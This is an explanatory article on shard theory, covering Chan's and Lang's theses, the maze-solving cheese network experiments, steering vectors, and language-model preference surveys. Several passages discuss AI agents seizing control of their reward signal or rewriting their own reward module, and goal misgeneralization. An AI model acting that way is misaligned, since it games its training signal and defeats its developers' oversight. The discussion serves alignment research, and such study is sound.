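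The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart collected more than a hundred sets of twins who grew up in different homes. On measures of religiosity and traditionalism, identical twins correlated at about 0.5, whether they had grown up apart or together. This is strong evidence against the theory that families determine values. It doesn't help decide between Turner and Miller, because on Turner's view too, twins with the same reward circuitry and learning parameters should become alike in different homes.

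The accounts make different predictions about identical twins raised in different cultures. If genes act through general settings, the twins should share a temperament but take their beliefs from their surroundings. If genes specify contents, the twins should also share some beliefs. One pair from the Minnesota study, Oskar Stöhr and Jack Yufe, grew up in very different cultures, Oskar as a Catholic in Nazi Germany and Jack as a Jew in Trinidad. As adults they had strikingly similar habits and temperaments, but each had absorbed the loyalties of the people who raised him. That fits Turner's account, but Miller would not have expected genes to specify a particular religion, and a single pair proves little. Most other separated twins grew up in similar Western countries, so there are too few pairs like Oskar and Jack to test the accounts properly.

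## Which testable predictions have been drawn from it?

Shard theory's claims about artificial agents are easier to test than its claims about people, because a developer can repeat the training of a small network but not a person's childhood. Two outsiders broke the theory down into claims that other people could check. Chan wrote nine theses, and Leon Lang, a scholar in the MATS programme, made his own list without reading Chan's.

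### Chan's nine theses

In shortened form, Chan's theses are:

1. It is useful to model an agent as a collection of shards.
2. Most shards care about things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and few care about raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor description of what the agent ends up pursuing.
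5. Shards that plan strategically will take control.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path its training takes, and little on its architecture (the design of its network).
7. Trainers can reliably shape an agent's final values by varying the reward schedule.
8. Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, is not a problem for alignment.
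9. Shard theory is a good account of how people form values.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a critic of shard theory, offered Chan a $3,000 prize for the post and suggested that he state each thesis in one sentence.

Several of these theses could not be refuted by an experiment. A model of agents as collections of shards can turn out to be less useful than another model, but not false. The thesis about goal misgeneralization is advice on how to divide up research. Shard theorists think that a flawed reward and an agent's flawed generalization from it can cancel out in predictable ways, so a trainer needn't solve the two problems separately. Chan thought that if the thesis about people failed, shard theory could still be a good model of AI, though it would be much less credible.

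Chan drew his most surprising prediction from the thesis about bids. If a baby's juice-shard has never called her attention to a juice pouch, he expected it to try this no more often than any other random action, because shards only use tactics that reward has already strengthened. If a person instead contained a small planner devoted to juice, the planner could come up with the tactic by itself. The two accounts differ about a tactic's first appearance, which a researcher could look for in a network's training record. But Chan also listed strategic shards among the theory's claims, and a strategic shard might well invent a tactic. The prediction can fail only if the theorist says beforehand that the shard in question doesn't plan.

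### Lang's bag of claims

In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Lang argues that it is confused to ask what shard theory predicts or whether one agrees with it, because shard theory is a collection of related claims that readers should evaluate one at a time. He describes ten claims, six of which can be stated without the word "shard", such as the claim that people learn most of their values within their lifetimes. Lang accepted four of the ten, two of them tentatively, and was undecided on the rest.

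Lang accepted only one claim about shards, which is little more than Pope and Turner's definition of a shard. He couldn't derive any prediction about a trained network from it, and remarked that "definitions do not constitute theorems". The other three claims he considered are more specific: that shards are inactive most of the time and act independently of one another, that they use a world model to agree on coherent plans, and that late in training they may bargain their way to a single utility function. Each builds on the one before, and Lang found the later ones harder to falsify. He wanted falsifiable predictions about today's systems before anyone modelled the last stages of a superintelligence's training.

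Separating the claims like this also makes the theory easier to protect from refutation, because a defender can drop whichever claim fails and still call the rest shard theory. To prevent that, shard theorists would have to say which claims belong to what Lakatos called the hard core, meaning the claims that can't be dropped without abandoning the theory. Lang doesn't sort them that way.

One of the claims he was undecided about leads to a numerical prediction, though he didn't draw it himself. If shards act independently, each adds its own amount to the log-probability of the actions it favors. Suppose an agent at a junction turns left 12 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of −2. A red square on the left raises the log-odds by 3, so the agent turns left 73 per cent of the time. A blue square there raises them by 1.5, which gives 38 per cent. With both squares on the left, the log-odds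 should be −2 + 3 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the agent should turn left 92 per cent of the time. An agent that simply heads for the best square available would ignore the blue one and stay at 73 per cent. The first three measurements fix the prediction for the fourth, so a researcher can't adjust it to fit the result.

### What would refute each claim

The table gives an observation that would refute each of seven claims from Chan's post, and one that would refute Turner's forecast about an agent trained to reach a red exit. Neither Chan nor Lang gave such an observation for every claim.

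| Prediction | What would refute it | What a single-goal or reward-maximizing account predicts | How risky it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Several contextual goals.** A trained agent competently pursues different things in different situations. | Most agents pursue the same thing wherever they are. | One goal everywhere, with any lapses due to lack of skill. | Risky if the theorist names the situations first. |
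| **Red exit.** The agent goes right when nothing is red and towards red when red is visible. | It searches the whole maze for the exit, or responds to only one of the two cues. | It looks for the exit on both sides, whatever the colors. | Fairly risky, but Turner said only that it "may" happen. |
| **No untried tactics.** A shard that doesn't plan uses only tactics that reward has strengthened. | Useful new tactics appear more often than chance allows. | The agent works out new tactics whenever they serve its goal. | Risky. |
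| **Reward is a poor description of the goal.** Agents don't decide mainly by reward. | Agents commonly abandon what they used to pursue in order to raise the reward signal. | The agent seizes control of the signal once it can. | Nearly uncontroversial that this can happen, risky that it usually will. |
| **Strategic shards take control.** Their influence grows during training while that of reflexes shrinks. | Reflexes keep their influence through long training. | There is no contest between shards. | Hard to fail without a timetable. |
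| **Path dependence.** Agents that meet the same tasks in a different order end up with different values. | Order makes little difference. | Agents converge on reward as training covers more tasks. | Nearly uncontroversial for some dependence, risky for a lot under most methods. |
| **Architecture independence.** Large networks of different designs form similar values from the same training. | The design changes the values more than a new random start does. | A reward maximizer also predicts agreement, since both designs would pursue reward. | Risky, because many researchers expect design to matter. |
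| **Reliable shaping.** A trainer can choose a reward schedule that produces the values she wants. | Repeats of one schedule produce agents with unrelated values. | The schedule stops mattering once the agent pursues reward. | Risky, but with no deadline. |

Hardly anyone doubts that an agent's early experience can matter. Chan's example is a simple learner that at first expects every action to go badly and always takes the action that looks best. The first route that brings any reward then looks better than the rest, so the learner follows it forever. He also cited a study by McCoy and colleagues, who trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of their training. On ordinary test questions they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. When they had to recognize that "the doctor visited the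 lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The study shows how to measure path dependence, although BERT was not learning from reward and a rule of inference isn't a value.

According to Chan, shard theorists expect a large degree of path dependence under almost all current methods of reinforcement learning. He was sceptical because idiosyncratic values lose reward on some tasks, so he expected varied training to remove them unless the agent hid them. He also expected pretraining and imitation of people to fix the problem of agents exploring too little. Neither side said how much path dependence would count as large.

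Chan called architecture independence, the claim that a network's design has little effect on the values it learns, very controversial. In his own work on small networks that do arithmetic, a transformer (the design behind most language models) did the addition with three to five wave frequencies, while a simpler network of about the same size used up to 50. Design therefore affects how a network calculates, but two networks that add differently could still learn the same values. The claim matters to shard theorists because they reason from brains to artificial networks, and these differ in design far more than a transformer differs from its rivals. Pope told Filan on AXRP that there was a "startling degree of convergence" between brains and artificial networks, since both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a little reinforcement on top. That similarity in how they learn doesn't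 show that they would come to value the same things.

Chan agreed that in principle a trainer could shape an agent's final values through the order of its experiences and the rewards it gets. He expected this to be hard in practice and thought the question was mainly empirical. Soares doubted that Turner's scheme for training an AI to value diamonds would work. Even if the agent came to care about diamonds to some extent, he thought, it would probably end up filling the universe with something that isn't quite diamond. According to Chan, shard theorists also accept that nobody may learn to choose the right experiences and rewards before AI transforms the world, so a trainer's failure today doesn't refute them.

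If values depend on the path of training but a trainer can control them, then they must depend on the things she chooses, such as the order of tasks, and very little on luck. One experiment could test the claims in the last three rows of the table together by training agents under several reward schedules, with two network designs and many random starts. Shard theorists should expect the schedule to change the agents' values a great deal, and the network design and random start to change them little. Path dependence alone would permit every agent to end up with different values, but a large effect of the random start would count against reliable shaping. The four addition networks settled on different frequencies after the same training, which is weak evidence that chance may matter more than the theory allows.

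### How much reward-seeking would be too much?

Chan agreed that an agent doesn't always pursue reward. Turner describes reward as a chisel that shapes the network. Chan borrowed a comparison from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in which treating reward as the agent's goal is like Newtonian mechanics, wrong but useful as a first approximation, and Turner's view is like general relativity. If this comparison holds, a test has to use a case where the two views predict different things, as Newtonian mechanics and general relativity do for Mercury's orbit.

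Chan suggested that reward-seeking should become more common as training becomes more varied. With more kinds of task, fewer stand-ins for reward, such as a color, will match it every time, and agents that pursue an imperfect stand-in will lose out to agents that pursue the reward itself. A shard theorist could predict that this won't happen.

Turner replied under Chan's post that such arguments leave out the mechanism. Wolves with sniper rifles would leave more offspring than other wolves, but no series of mutations leads from a wolf to a rifle. Likewise, a learning algorithm updates an agent only on what the agent actually did. Turner imagined that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could earn a million points through a glitch by making 300 exact moves in a row. Training "selects" for using the glitch, but the program would never stumble on it in any realistic amount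 of time. So Turner's account also makes the falsifiable prediction that agents will not exploit a source of reward that neither they nor anything they have learned from has come across.

In the same thread, Turner gave about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that agents end up deciding mainly by a tight correlate of reward, such as the stored reward number or an internal representation of the reward function. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that they care at least somewhat about reward as an end, so that an agent picks the option with more reward when all else is equal. He believed that people care about reward in this weaker way, but said he was confused about people and might easily change his mind.

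The lower figure is a risky forecast. Suppose a rival had put the same chance at 50 per cent. If agents turn out to decide mainly by reward, the rival will have given that outcome about 14 times the probability that Turner did, taking his figure as 3.5 per cent. If they don't, Turner will have given the actual outcome about twice the probability that the rival did. The 60 per cent figure carries almost no risk, because against a rival at 50 per cent, neither outcome could favor either forecaster by more than a factor of 1.25. Turner thought a little reward-seeking more likely than not, so finding it in an agent, as researchers have with some recent language models, does not count against him.

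The lower figure is still hard to grade, because Turner didn't say which agents he meant or how an observer could tell that an agent decided "primarily" by reward. One commenter who asked what he meant distinguished an AI that rewrites its own reward module to output the largest possible number from one that only tries to score well by its original reward function. The commenter also distinguished forecasts about current systems from forecasts about systems of any size. The commenter agreed with Turner that AIs would not generally rewrite their reward modules, however capable they became, but was less sure about the other forecasts.

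Turner later restricted his claim to model-free methods, which removed many of the cases that could have refuted it. Seth Herd, answering the question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, pointed out that people plan with a model of the world, at least for important decisions, so the restricted claim doesn't cover them. He expected the AI systems most worth worrying about to pursue reward even more than people do, unless their developers took great care to prevent it. The restriction also removes some of Turner's evidence. Shard theorists had pointed to the fact that most people don't live only for pleasure, but that fact can't support the claim if the claim doesn't cover people.

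### Forecasts that hold "in some contexts"

Shard theorists usually expect an agent to pursue a goal in some contexts and not in others. If the prediction is only that an agent will pursue cheese in some contexts, no single observation can refute it, because the agent might still pursue cheese in a context nobody has tried. Popper made this point about all claims that something exists somewhere.

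Testing many situations can make such a forecast very likely to succeed by chance. Suppose an agent has no interest in cheese but heads towards it by accident in one type of situation out of ten. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated types of situation has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one where the agent seems to want cheese. If she had named a single type beforehand, the chance of a false success would have been 10 per cent.

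A forecast is also hard to refute if it holds only "until" some unspecified change. One commenter on *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thought that shard theory described current language models well but didn't rule out later systems becoming maximizers of a single goal or coming to pursue reward. He expected both changes as systems became smarter and reflected more. If a theorist doesn't say what would cause the change or when, she can say that an agent with many goals hasn't changed yet and that an agent with one goal has. The claim that strategic shards take control has the same problem, but a proposed mechanism could make it testable. Chan explained that a "be healthy" shard might steer a person away from the sweet shop, so that the sweets-shard never activates and is never reinforced. A researcher could train some agents that can avoid the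 cues for their reflexes and others that can't. The reflexes should then fade mainly in the agents that can avoid the cues. If they fade equally in both, Chan's mechanism isn't what weakens them.

The red-exit forecast is better than most because Turner predicted what the trained agent would do in two situations. Starting in the middle of a new maze, it would go right if nothing was red and left if there was a red square on the left. None of three single goals would produce both results. An agent that had learned only to go right would ignore the red square, one that had learned only to go to red things would have no direction when nothing was red, and one that had learned to reach the exit would search both sides of the maze.

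Like "may", the words "visible" and "competently" make the forecast harder to falsify. If the network sees the whole maze at once, "visible" adds little, and Turner should say simply that the maze contains a red square. "Competently" lets a defender blame an agent's failure on poor skill, unless Turner says how well the agent has to perform. A sharper version, with numbers chosen only for illustration, might involve training 20 agents from different random starts and testing each on 200 new mazes without any red and 200 with a red square on the left. The forecast would succeed if at least 15 of the agents ended up on the right in 80 per cent of the mazes without red and reached the red square in 80 per cent of the others. It would fail if fewer than ten did, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

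A successful prediction would still not show that the agent has two shards. As with the mouse and its cheese, a researcher would have to intervene inside the network to rule out a single utility function.

Chan suggested running tests on the small agents that Langosco and colleagues had used in 2022 to study goal misgeneralization. He also wanted researchers to measure how much an agent's values depend on its path through training and on its architecture. Turner's team took one of the 2022 agents, a network trained to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes, and wrote down predictions before examining it.

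## How did predictions registered before the maze experiments fare?

Turner's team tested shard theory on one of fifteen networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to cheese. The networks differed in how far from the top-right corner the cheese could be during training. For the chosen network, it was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When Langosco's group then put cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead. Videos of this already existed, so forecasting in 2023 that the mouse would visit the corner deserved little credit. It was harder to predict when the mouse would prefer the corner, or what inside the network made it do so.

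### How the mouse learned

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. It trained with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated mazes over 200 million steps. At each step the network received a picture of the whole maze and chose to move in one of four directions or stay put. The mouse started at the bottom left, and its only reward was 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the game. The mazes had no loops, so there was only one shortest route between any two squares.

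By the end of training, the mouse found the cheese almost every time. Every reward had come when the mouse was at the cheese and near the top-right corner. According to shard theory, both the cheese and the corner could have come to influence its decisions, and each influence should be strongest in situations like those in which the mouse had been rewarded.

### What readers forecast

Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong) published a list of questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* less than two weeks before his team released its first results in March 2023. The team had already finished the first phase of its experiments. Its members had written down their own forecasts during the work to guard against hindsight bias, but they kept these private and invited readers to post theirs. Turner promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches,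 and to publish the team's answers later.

Some questions asked about behavior, such as whether the mouse would be more likely to take cheese that was closer. Others asked whether the team could edit the network's internal activity to make the mouse ignore cheese or go to a chosen square. The question closest to the dispute over shard theory asked readers to divide 100 per cent among three descriptions of the network: it has a single goal that it "plans" over in some reasonable sense, it has several goals that different contexts activate, or it is something weirder than either. Five readers answered at least part of this question.

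| Forecaster | Single planned goal | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| E | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Forecaster A, whose figures appear in TurnTrout's Alignment Forum thread, had discussed the results with the team and warned that he might be partly spoiled. Forecaster E's answer has no clear date and may have come after the results.

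Only E thought a single goal likely. E also gave an 85 per cent chance that the team would conclude that the network combined at least two "sub-policies", one for cheese and one for the corner. These answers are consistent only if a network with a single planned goal can also contain two sub-policies, or if E expected the team to reach a wrong conclusion. The forecast was worded "we will conclude", so the team would judge the outcome itself, and Forecaster B answered "conclude what you want%".

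Most of the readers made similar forecasts about behavior, but for different reasons. Reader A expected the mouse to go right in general but turn aside for cheese within about five squares, because a single cheese-finding routine that worked everywhere would be easiest for a convolutional network to learn. Reader B expected a kind of signal spreading out from the cheese, competing with a rule of thumb about the corner. Neither needed the idea of a shard, so forecasting that the mouse would go for nearby cheese and otherwise head for the corner does little to distinguish shard theory from ordinary reasoning about how such networks learn.

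### When the mouse went for the cheese

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) focused on mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in these mazes 69.1 per cent of the time. The paper by Mini and colleagues, which excluded mazes with cheese in the training region, reported 71.4 per cent over 5,239 mazes.

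They then tried to predict the mouse's choice from distances in the maze, using logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to estimate a probability. Three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. An increase in any of these distances made the mouse less likely to take the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the distances removed a bit more than a third of the errors. No formula could remove all of them, because the network picks its moves partly at random.

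The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. In one pair of mazes that Turner and colleagues show, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from it. This counts against the simplest single-goal account, in which the mouse wants cheese equally wherever it lies and discounts it only for the length of the walk. It fits shard theory better, since the mouse found all its cheese near the corner in training. But the team says it noticed this pattern while watching videos, so the regression was not a blind forecast. Forecaster D did predict the pattern, with 90 per cent credence.

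The team's best claim to a risky prediction is that the mouse would be more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance to it from the decision square was shorter. Turner had proposed testing this before the project began, and he and his colleagues say they predicted the effect by shard theory reasoning. A mouse trying to arrive quickly should respond only to the number of steps it has to walk, even if the cheese is just behind a wall. If straight-line distance also affects its choice, something other than travel time must be influencing it. Forecaster A expected the same effect, and thought straight-line distance would matter instead of steps.

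The evidence that visual closeness to the cheese makes the mouse pursue it is weak. Dropping straight-line distance from the regression lowered its accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, and on a second batch of 10,000 runs, including it sometimes didn't help at all. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on the thirteen of Langosco's networks that pursued cheese outside the corner region, including the one they had studied. The number of steps to the cheese and the distance from cheese to corner had the expected effect in all thirteen. Straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected effect in nine, though barely in two of those, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The paper's main text still says that visual closeness activates the mouse's pursuit of cheese, though its appendix is more cautious. Turner later wrote that he should not have made the effect a headline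 result.

Another of the team's forecasts failed. The mouse had found cheese only near the corner, so the team expected it to be less interested in cheese when its decision square was far from the corner. The first regression showed the opposite effect, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they were confused. A reader found the result unsurprising, because a mouse with further to walk to the corner has more reason to settle for the cheese. Further analysis suggested that the reversed effect was a statistical artifact. When distance is the only variable in the regression, its effect has the expected sign, but it predicts the choice no better than always guessing "cheese". Forecaster D had put the probability of the expected effect at between 32 and 40 per cent, depending on how distance was measured.

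In training, the cheese was near the corner, and the mouse was near the corner and usually near the cheese when it had to choose a path. If a shard activates in situations similar to those in training, any of these features could matter. In the experiments, the cheese's closeness to the corner and the number of steps from the mouse to the cheese clearly mattered. The distance between the mouse and the cheese on the screen may have mattered a little, and the mouse's own closeness to the corner didn't seem to matter. Shard theory did not specify in advance which features would count, so it could have accommodated several other combinations.

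Some of the questions were also hard to grade. Turner had asked about each distance "controlling for the other factors on the list", but the list included the cheese's straight-line distances to the corner square and to the five-by-five region around it. These were so nearly identical that the regression could not reliably assign an effect to one or the other. Forecaster D gave a probability of at least 80 per cent to four forecasts about the cheese's distance from the corner or its region. In the regression on all six useful distances, only the forecast about the straight-line distance to the corner square was clearly right. The other three distances had effects that were close to zero or in the opposite direction to the forecast.

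### What editing the network showed

The team then looked for the mouse's goals inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 squares by 16. Eleven of them tracked the cheese, in that when the team moved the cheese in the picture, a patch of high numbers in each one moved with it. To test whether these channels carried any other information, Mini and colleagues replaced their contents with numbers from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the location of the cheese, the 11 per cent should have been close to zero, so they must carry a little more.

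Another measure of the same thing showed a weaker effect than Turner would have expected. Replacing the channels changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese was elsewhere and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. Replacing eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent respectively.

Mini and colleagues changed one number out of 32,768, setting a single square in one cheese-tracking channel to a high value, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best towards the upper right. They measured the effect by the average probability of each correct step on the direct route to the target, which was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. If the probability were 0.647 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move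 only about 1 per cent of the time. Moving the real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the team concluded that it had not found all of the cheese-seeking machinery.

Readers gave a chance of between 1 and 40 per cent that the team could steer the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75 per cent of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01 per cent of the network's activity. One altered number is about 0.003 per cent of the activity at its layer alone, so the edit was small enough. Neither the post nor the paper reports whether it worked in 75 per cent of mazes, and "a range" of places is vague. Another reader gave a 75 per cent chance that the team would fail to steer the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. When the reader asked how this had gone, Turner guessed, without running the numbers, that steering succeeded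 about 50 per cent of the time towards the top left and 14 per cent towards the bottom right.

The team's "cheese vector", the steering vector that made the mouse mostly ignore cheese, was the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it blinds the network to cheese in one part of the picture. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with cheese in the same place. It did, when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The prediction was small but risky, and it was about the editing method rather than about how values form.

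Subtracting the cheese vector is roughly the first test from the earlier example of the mouse with three descriptions. The real mouse still goes to the corner, which is evidence against the single-rule description. The second test requires switching off the corner-seeking part, and the team made a "top-right vector" that might have done this. Adding the vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. So the experiment that would best distinguish two shards from one utility function has not been done.

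One reader of the results doubted that the channels were part of a motivation, since they might only record where the cheese is, which would be a belief. Turner answered that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever computation in the network draws the mouse towards a target that tracks the cheese, so changing where the network places the cheese also changes the motivation. A reply that appears to come from Grietzer added that different channels seem to start pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. That would be better evidence for shards than channels that record the cheese's location, which a mouse with one fixed desire for cheese would also need. The team had only preliminary evidence of such differences, from a channel that, when edited, affected the mouse mainly in certain parts of the maze.

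### Who scored the forecasts?

A rival of shard theory who expected the network to plan towards a single goal would have been wrong. Turner and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned such a goal, and noted that recent forecasters had expected this. Four of the five forecasters in the table had put the probability of a single goal at 10 per cent or less.

It is harder to say which of the other descriptions fits best. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network "pursues multiple, context-dependent goals". C gave that description 60 per cent and D gave it 20, so their conclusion favors C over D by three to one. But when the team asked in an earlier post whether the mouse has a corner shard and a cheese shard, it answered "not quite". The team had expected those two goals and had dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions, a mistake it noticed only late in the project. In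 some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. A reader who counts this as "something weirder" would favor D over C by more than two to one. Nobody had said beforehand what the network would have to do to fit one description and not the other.

The team's own forecasts could settle more, because they show what people who believed in shard theory thought it implied. One reader said he couldn't see how the project bore on shard theory. In reply, Turner listed some of the theory's claims, such as that researchers can influence the smaller parts of a goal separately, and said he thought the team had looked for shards and found them. He also said he would not have tried the project or its interventions without the theory, but that working out how much credit it deserved would mean going back over his preregistered predictions and the reasoning behind them.

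Turner and his colleagues promised a post doing this, but it doesn't seem to have appeared as of October 2026. Their own forecasts are on public record only in scattered remarks, in which they said that they had predicted the effect of straight-line distance, that they had got the sign of another distance's effect wrong, and that Turner had been too excited to write down a forecast before editing the single number. Turner also told a reader that the team did not have answers to all the questions, because he had included some to avoid giving away what it had found.

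The answer to one of Turner's questions would have been especially useful for assessing his claim that such agents do not pursue reward. PPO trains a second output of the network, called the value head, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. Turner asked how often the mouse's most likely move would also be the one that leads to the highest estimate. Forecaster B gave an 85 per cent chance that the two would match at three-quarters or more of decision squares, and C gave 20 per cent. The results post does not report the answer and lists the measurement as work for later release.

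The only forecasts Turner has publicly scored concern steering. In January 2023, after the cheese vector had worked in a few mazes, he gave a 60 per cent chance that similar additions and subtractions could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He cut this to 35 per cent in early March when other vectors failed on the maze network, and raised it to 65 per cent a few days later. In 2024 Anthropic amplified the internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in its language model Claude and released the resulting version, which brought up the bridge at every opportunity. Turner then returned to the thread to "claim the points" and called himself extremely prescient. He had good reason to be pleased, but the result supported the steering technique rather than shard theory.

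### Forecasts without stated assumptions

A reader of Turner's questions praised the exercise but asked whether the team had also written down what it expected if a given assumption held and if it failed. The reader argued that someone who records only a forecast can explain away a miss and keep their favorite assumptions. Turner doesn't appear to have replied.

The forecast with the wrong sign illustrates the reader's point. It depended on the theory's claim that reinforcement acts most strongly in similar situations, but also on two assumptions: that situations can be similar in the mouse's distance from the corner, and that the regression could separate the effect of one distance from the others. When the forecast failed, the team suspected the regression, and further checks supported the suspicion. Questioning an auxiliary assumption in this way was reasonable because the checks could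 have shown that the suspicion was wrong. But the checks removed the contrary result without producing the expected one. With a note written in advance, such as "if distance from the corner has no effect, I will conclude that shards do not respond to it", the failure would have been a finding about shards.

In the comments on the results, Turner argued that if training strongly selected for goals that maximize reward, this network should always go to the cheese, because a mouse that merely went to the corner region often got nothing in training. Instead, the mouse had learned several goals, not all of which earned full reward in training. He thought this refuted "extremely confident" versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects for reward-maximizing goals. Another commenter asked whether anyone held a view that extreme, since it implied that a network that simply memorized its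 training data would nearly always win, and he had never seen anyone predict that.

### One small network and a bet on a stronger one

The paper ends by suggesting that policy networks in general may be well understood as pursuing multiple context-dependent goals. The evidence came mostly from one small network, the first and only one the team examined for its initial results. One LessWrong commenter thought this evidence was too weak to show how smarter agents make decisions. He expected a simpler account, that the agent just seeks cheese, to predict behavior better as agents improved.

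Turner answered that the network was not weak for its task. It got the cheese nearly every time in training, and a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to do this. Mini had retrained networks of the same design and found similar behavior. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the corner instead.

To make his objection testable, the commenter then proposed training an agent on the same mazes with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment as well as a policy. He offered to bet at even odds that the agent would reach the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time when the cheese could be anywhere, and he put the chance of it doing so more than 99 per cent of the time at about 20 per cent. He also offered a small bounty to anyone who would run the experiment. Turner said he would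 be somewhat surprised by a figure above 90 per cent and very surprised by one above 99. He expected the cheese vector to work on such an agent if it had the same network design and settings as the original.

This would have been a better test than most, because the two sides named a number and a training method and disagreed about the result. No one seems to have run it. Turner said in advance that the result would matter little for shard theory as applied to language models, since the most capable systems of the time relied on PPO or something like it. He later restricted his claim about reward to model-free methods, which would exclude a DreamerV3 agent.

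The commenter thought the training task might matter more than the strength of the network. He predicted that if the cheese appeared in 25 fixed squares scattered across the maze, the mouse would almost always find it in testing. Turner agreed that this might well produce something closer to a single, global interest in cheese. The commenter also predicted that the network trained on the 15-by-15 region would reach the cheese more than 95 per cent of the time. Turner replied "Nice prediction!" and included a graph from Langosco's paper.

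When the commenter asked what would happen if the cheese lay in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner during training, Turner was less sure. He guessed that a mouse that didn't go for the cheese would end up far to the right, either high or low. He leaned towards a general habit of going right but said that the network might instead have separate shards for the two corners, or something else entirely. He was therefore unsure how many shards a simple training history would produce, which a theory of how reinforcement forms shards should predict.

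### Later tests of game-playing agents

On 1 April 2023 TurnTrout published an April Fools' post about a language model that shared the values of LessWrong users. The post claimed that experiments had confirmed shard theory, but this is not a real result.

In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a student on the AI safety training programme ARENA later studied the same maze mouse network. He described the same basic behavior, in which the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and very rarely gets stuck somewhere unexpected. Because both studies examined the same network, they can't show how often training produces mice that behave this way.

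*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a more recent post, extends the work to an agent that collects several kinds of object. Mini and colleagues found channels in the maze network that tracked the cheese, but this agent's channels did not specialize in particular targets. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers showed the same lack of specialization. The network seemed to choose its target by marking regions of the map with strongly negative numbers, which became more positive as the agent collected things there. Even so, adding one constant to every number in a channel could completely redirect the agent.

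That result supports the weaker claim that researchers can steer an agent by editing its internal activity. It fits less well with the idea that each goal has its own machinery that switches on and off independently, as Turner's 2024 definition of a shard requires. A defender could reply that goals may share channels and still be separate circuits, and the maze paper describes goal representations as redundant and distributed. But the cheese channels were the most concrete parts of a shard that anyone had proposed, and they look more like a feature of one trained mouse agent now that a network has been shown to pursue several targets without specialized channels. Nobody seems to have published a test that trains many agents under several reward schedules and grades forecasts made from those schedules alone.

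## What do results from language models since 2024 show about it?

Since 2024, people arguing about shard theory have mostly pointed to language models instead of maze-solving networks. Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text, usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which a person, another model or an automatic check grades its work. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard requires reinforcement events, so it covers only what reinforcement learning builds. Supporters often apply the theory to the whole model anyway, so a result can count for or against them only if they said in advance what they expected.

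### Consistent answers to one kind of question

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question with the options in both orders and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then looked for scores that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

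P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. If x averages one unit more than y and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

The scores fitted larger models better. The largest models also contradicted themselves, by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples the team sampled, whereas a model answering at random would do so in a quarter of them. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models increasingly resemble expected-utility maximizers.

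Shard theory doesn't rule this out. Udell had suggested that shards which negotiate well would look like one blended utility function, and Chan had listed the claim that strategic shards take control. Neither said how capable a model would have to be for this to happen, and no shard theorist seems to have forecast what such a survey would find. The commenter who expected a single goal to describe the maze agents better as they improved came closer to predicting the trend. However, he was talking about what agents do, and the survey records only which letter a model picks.

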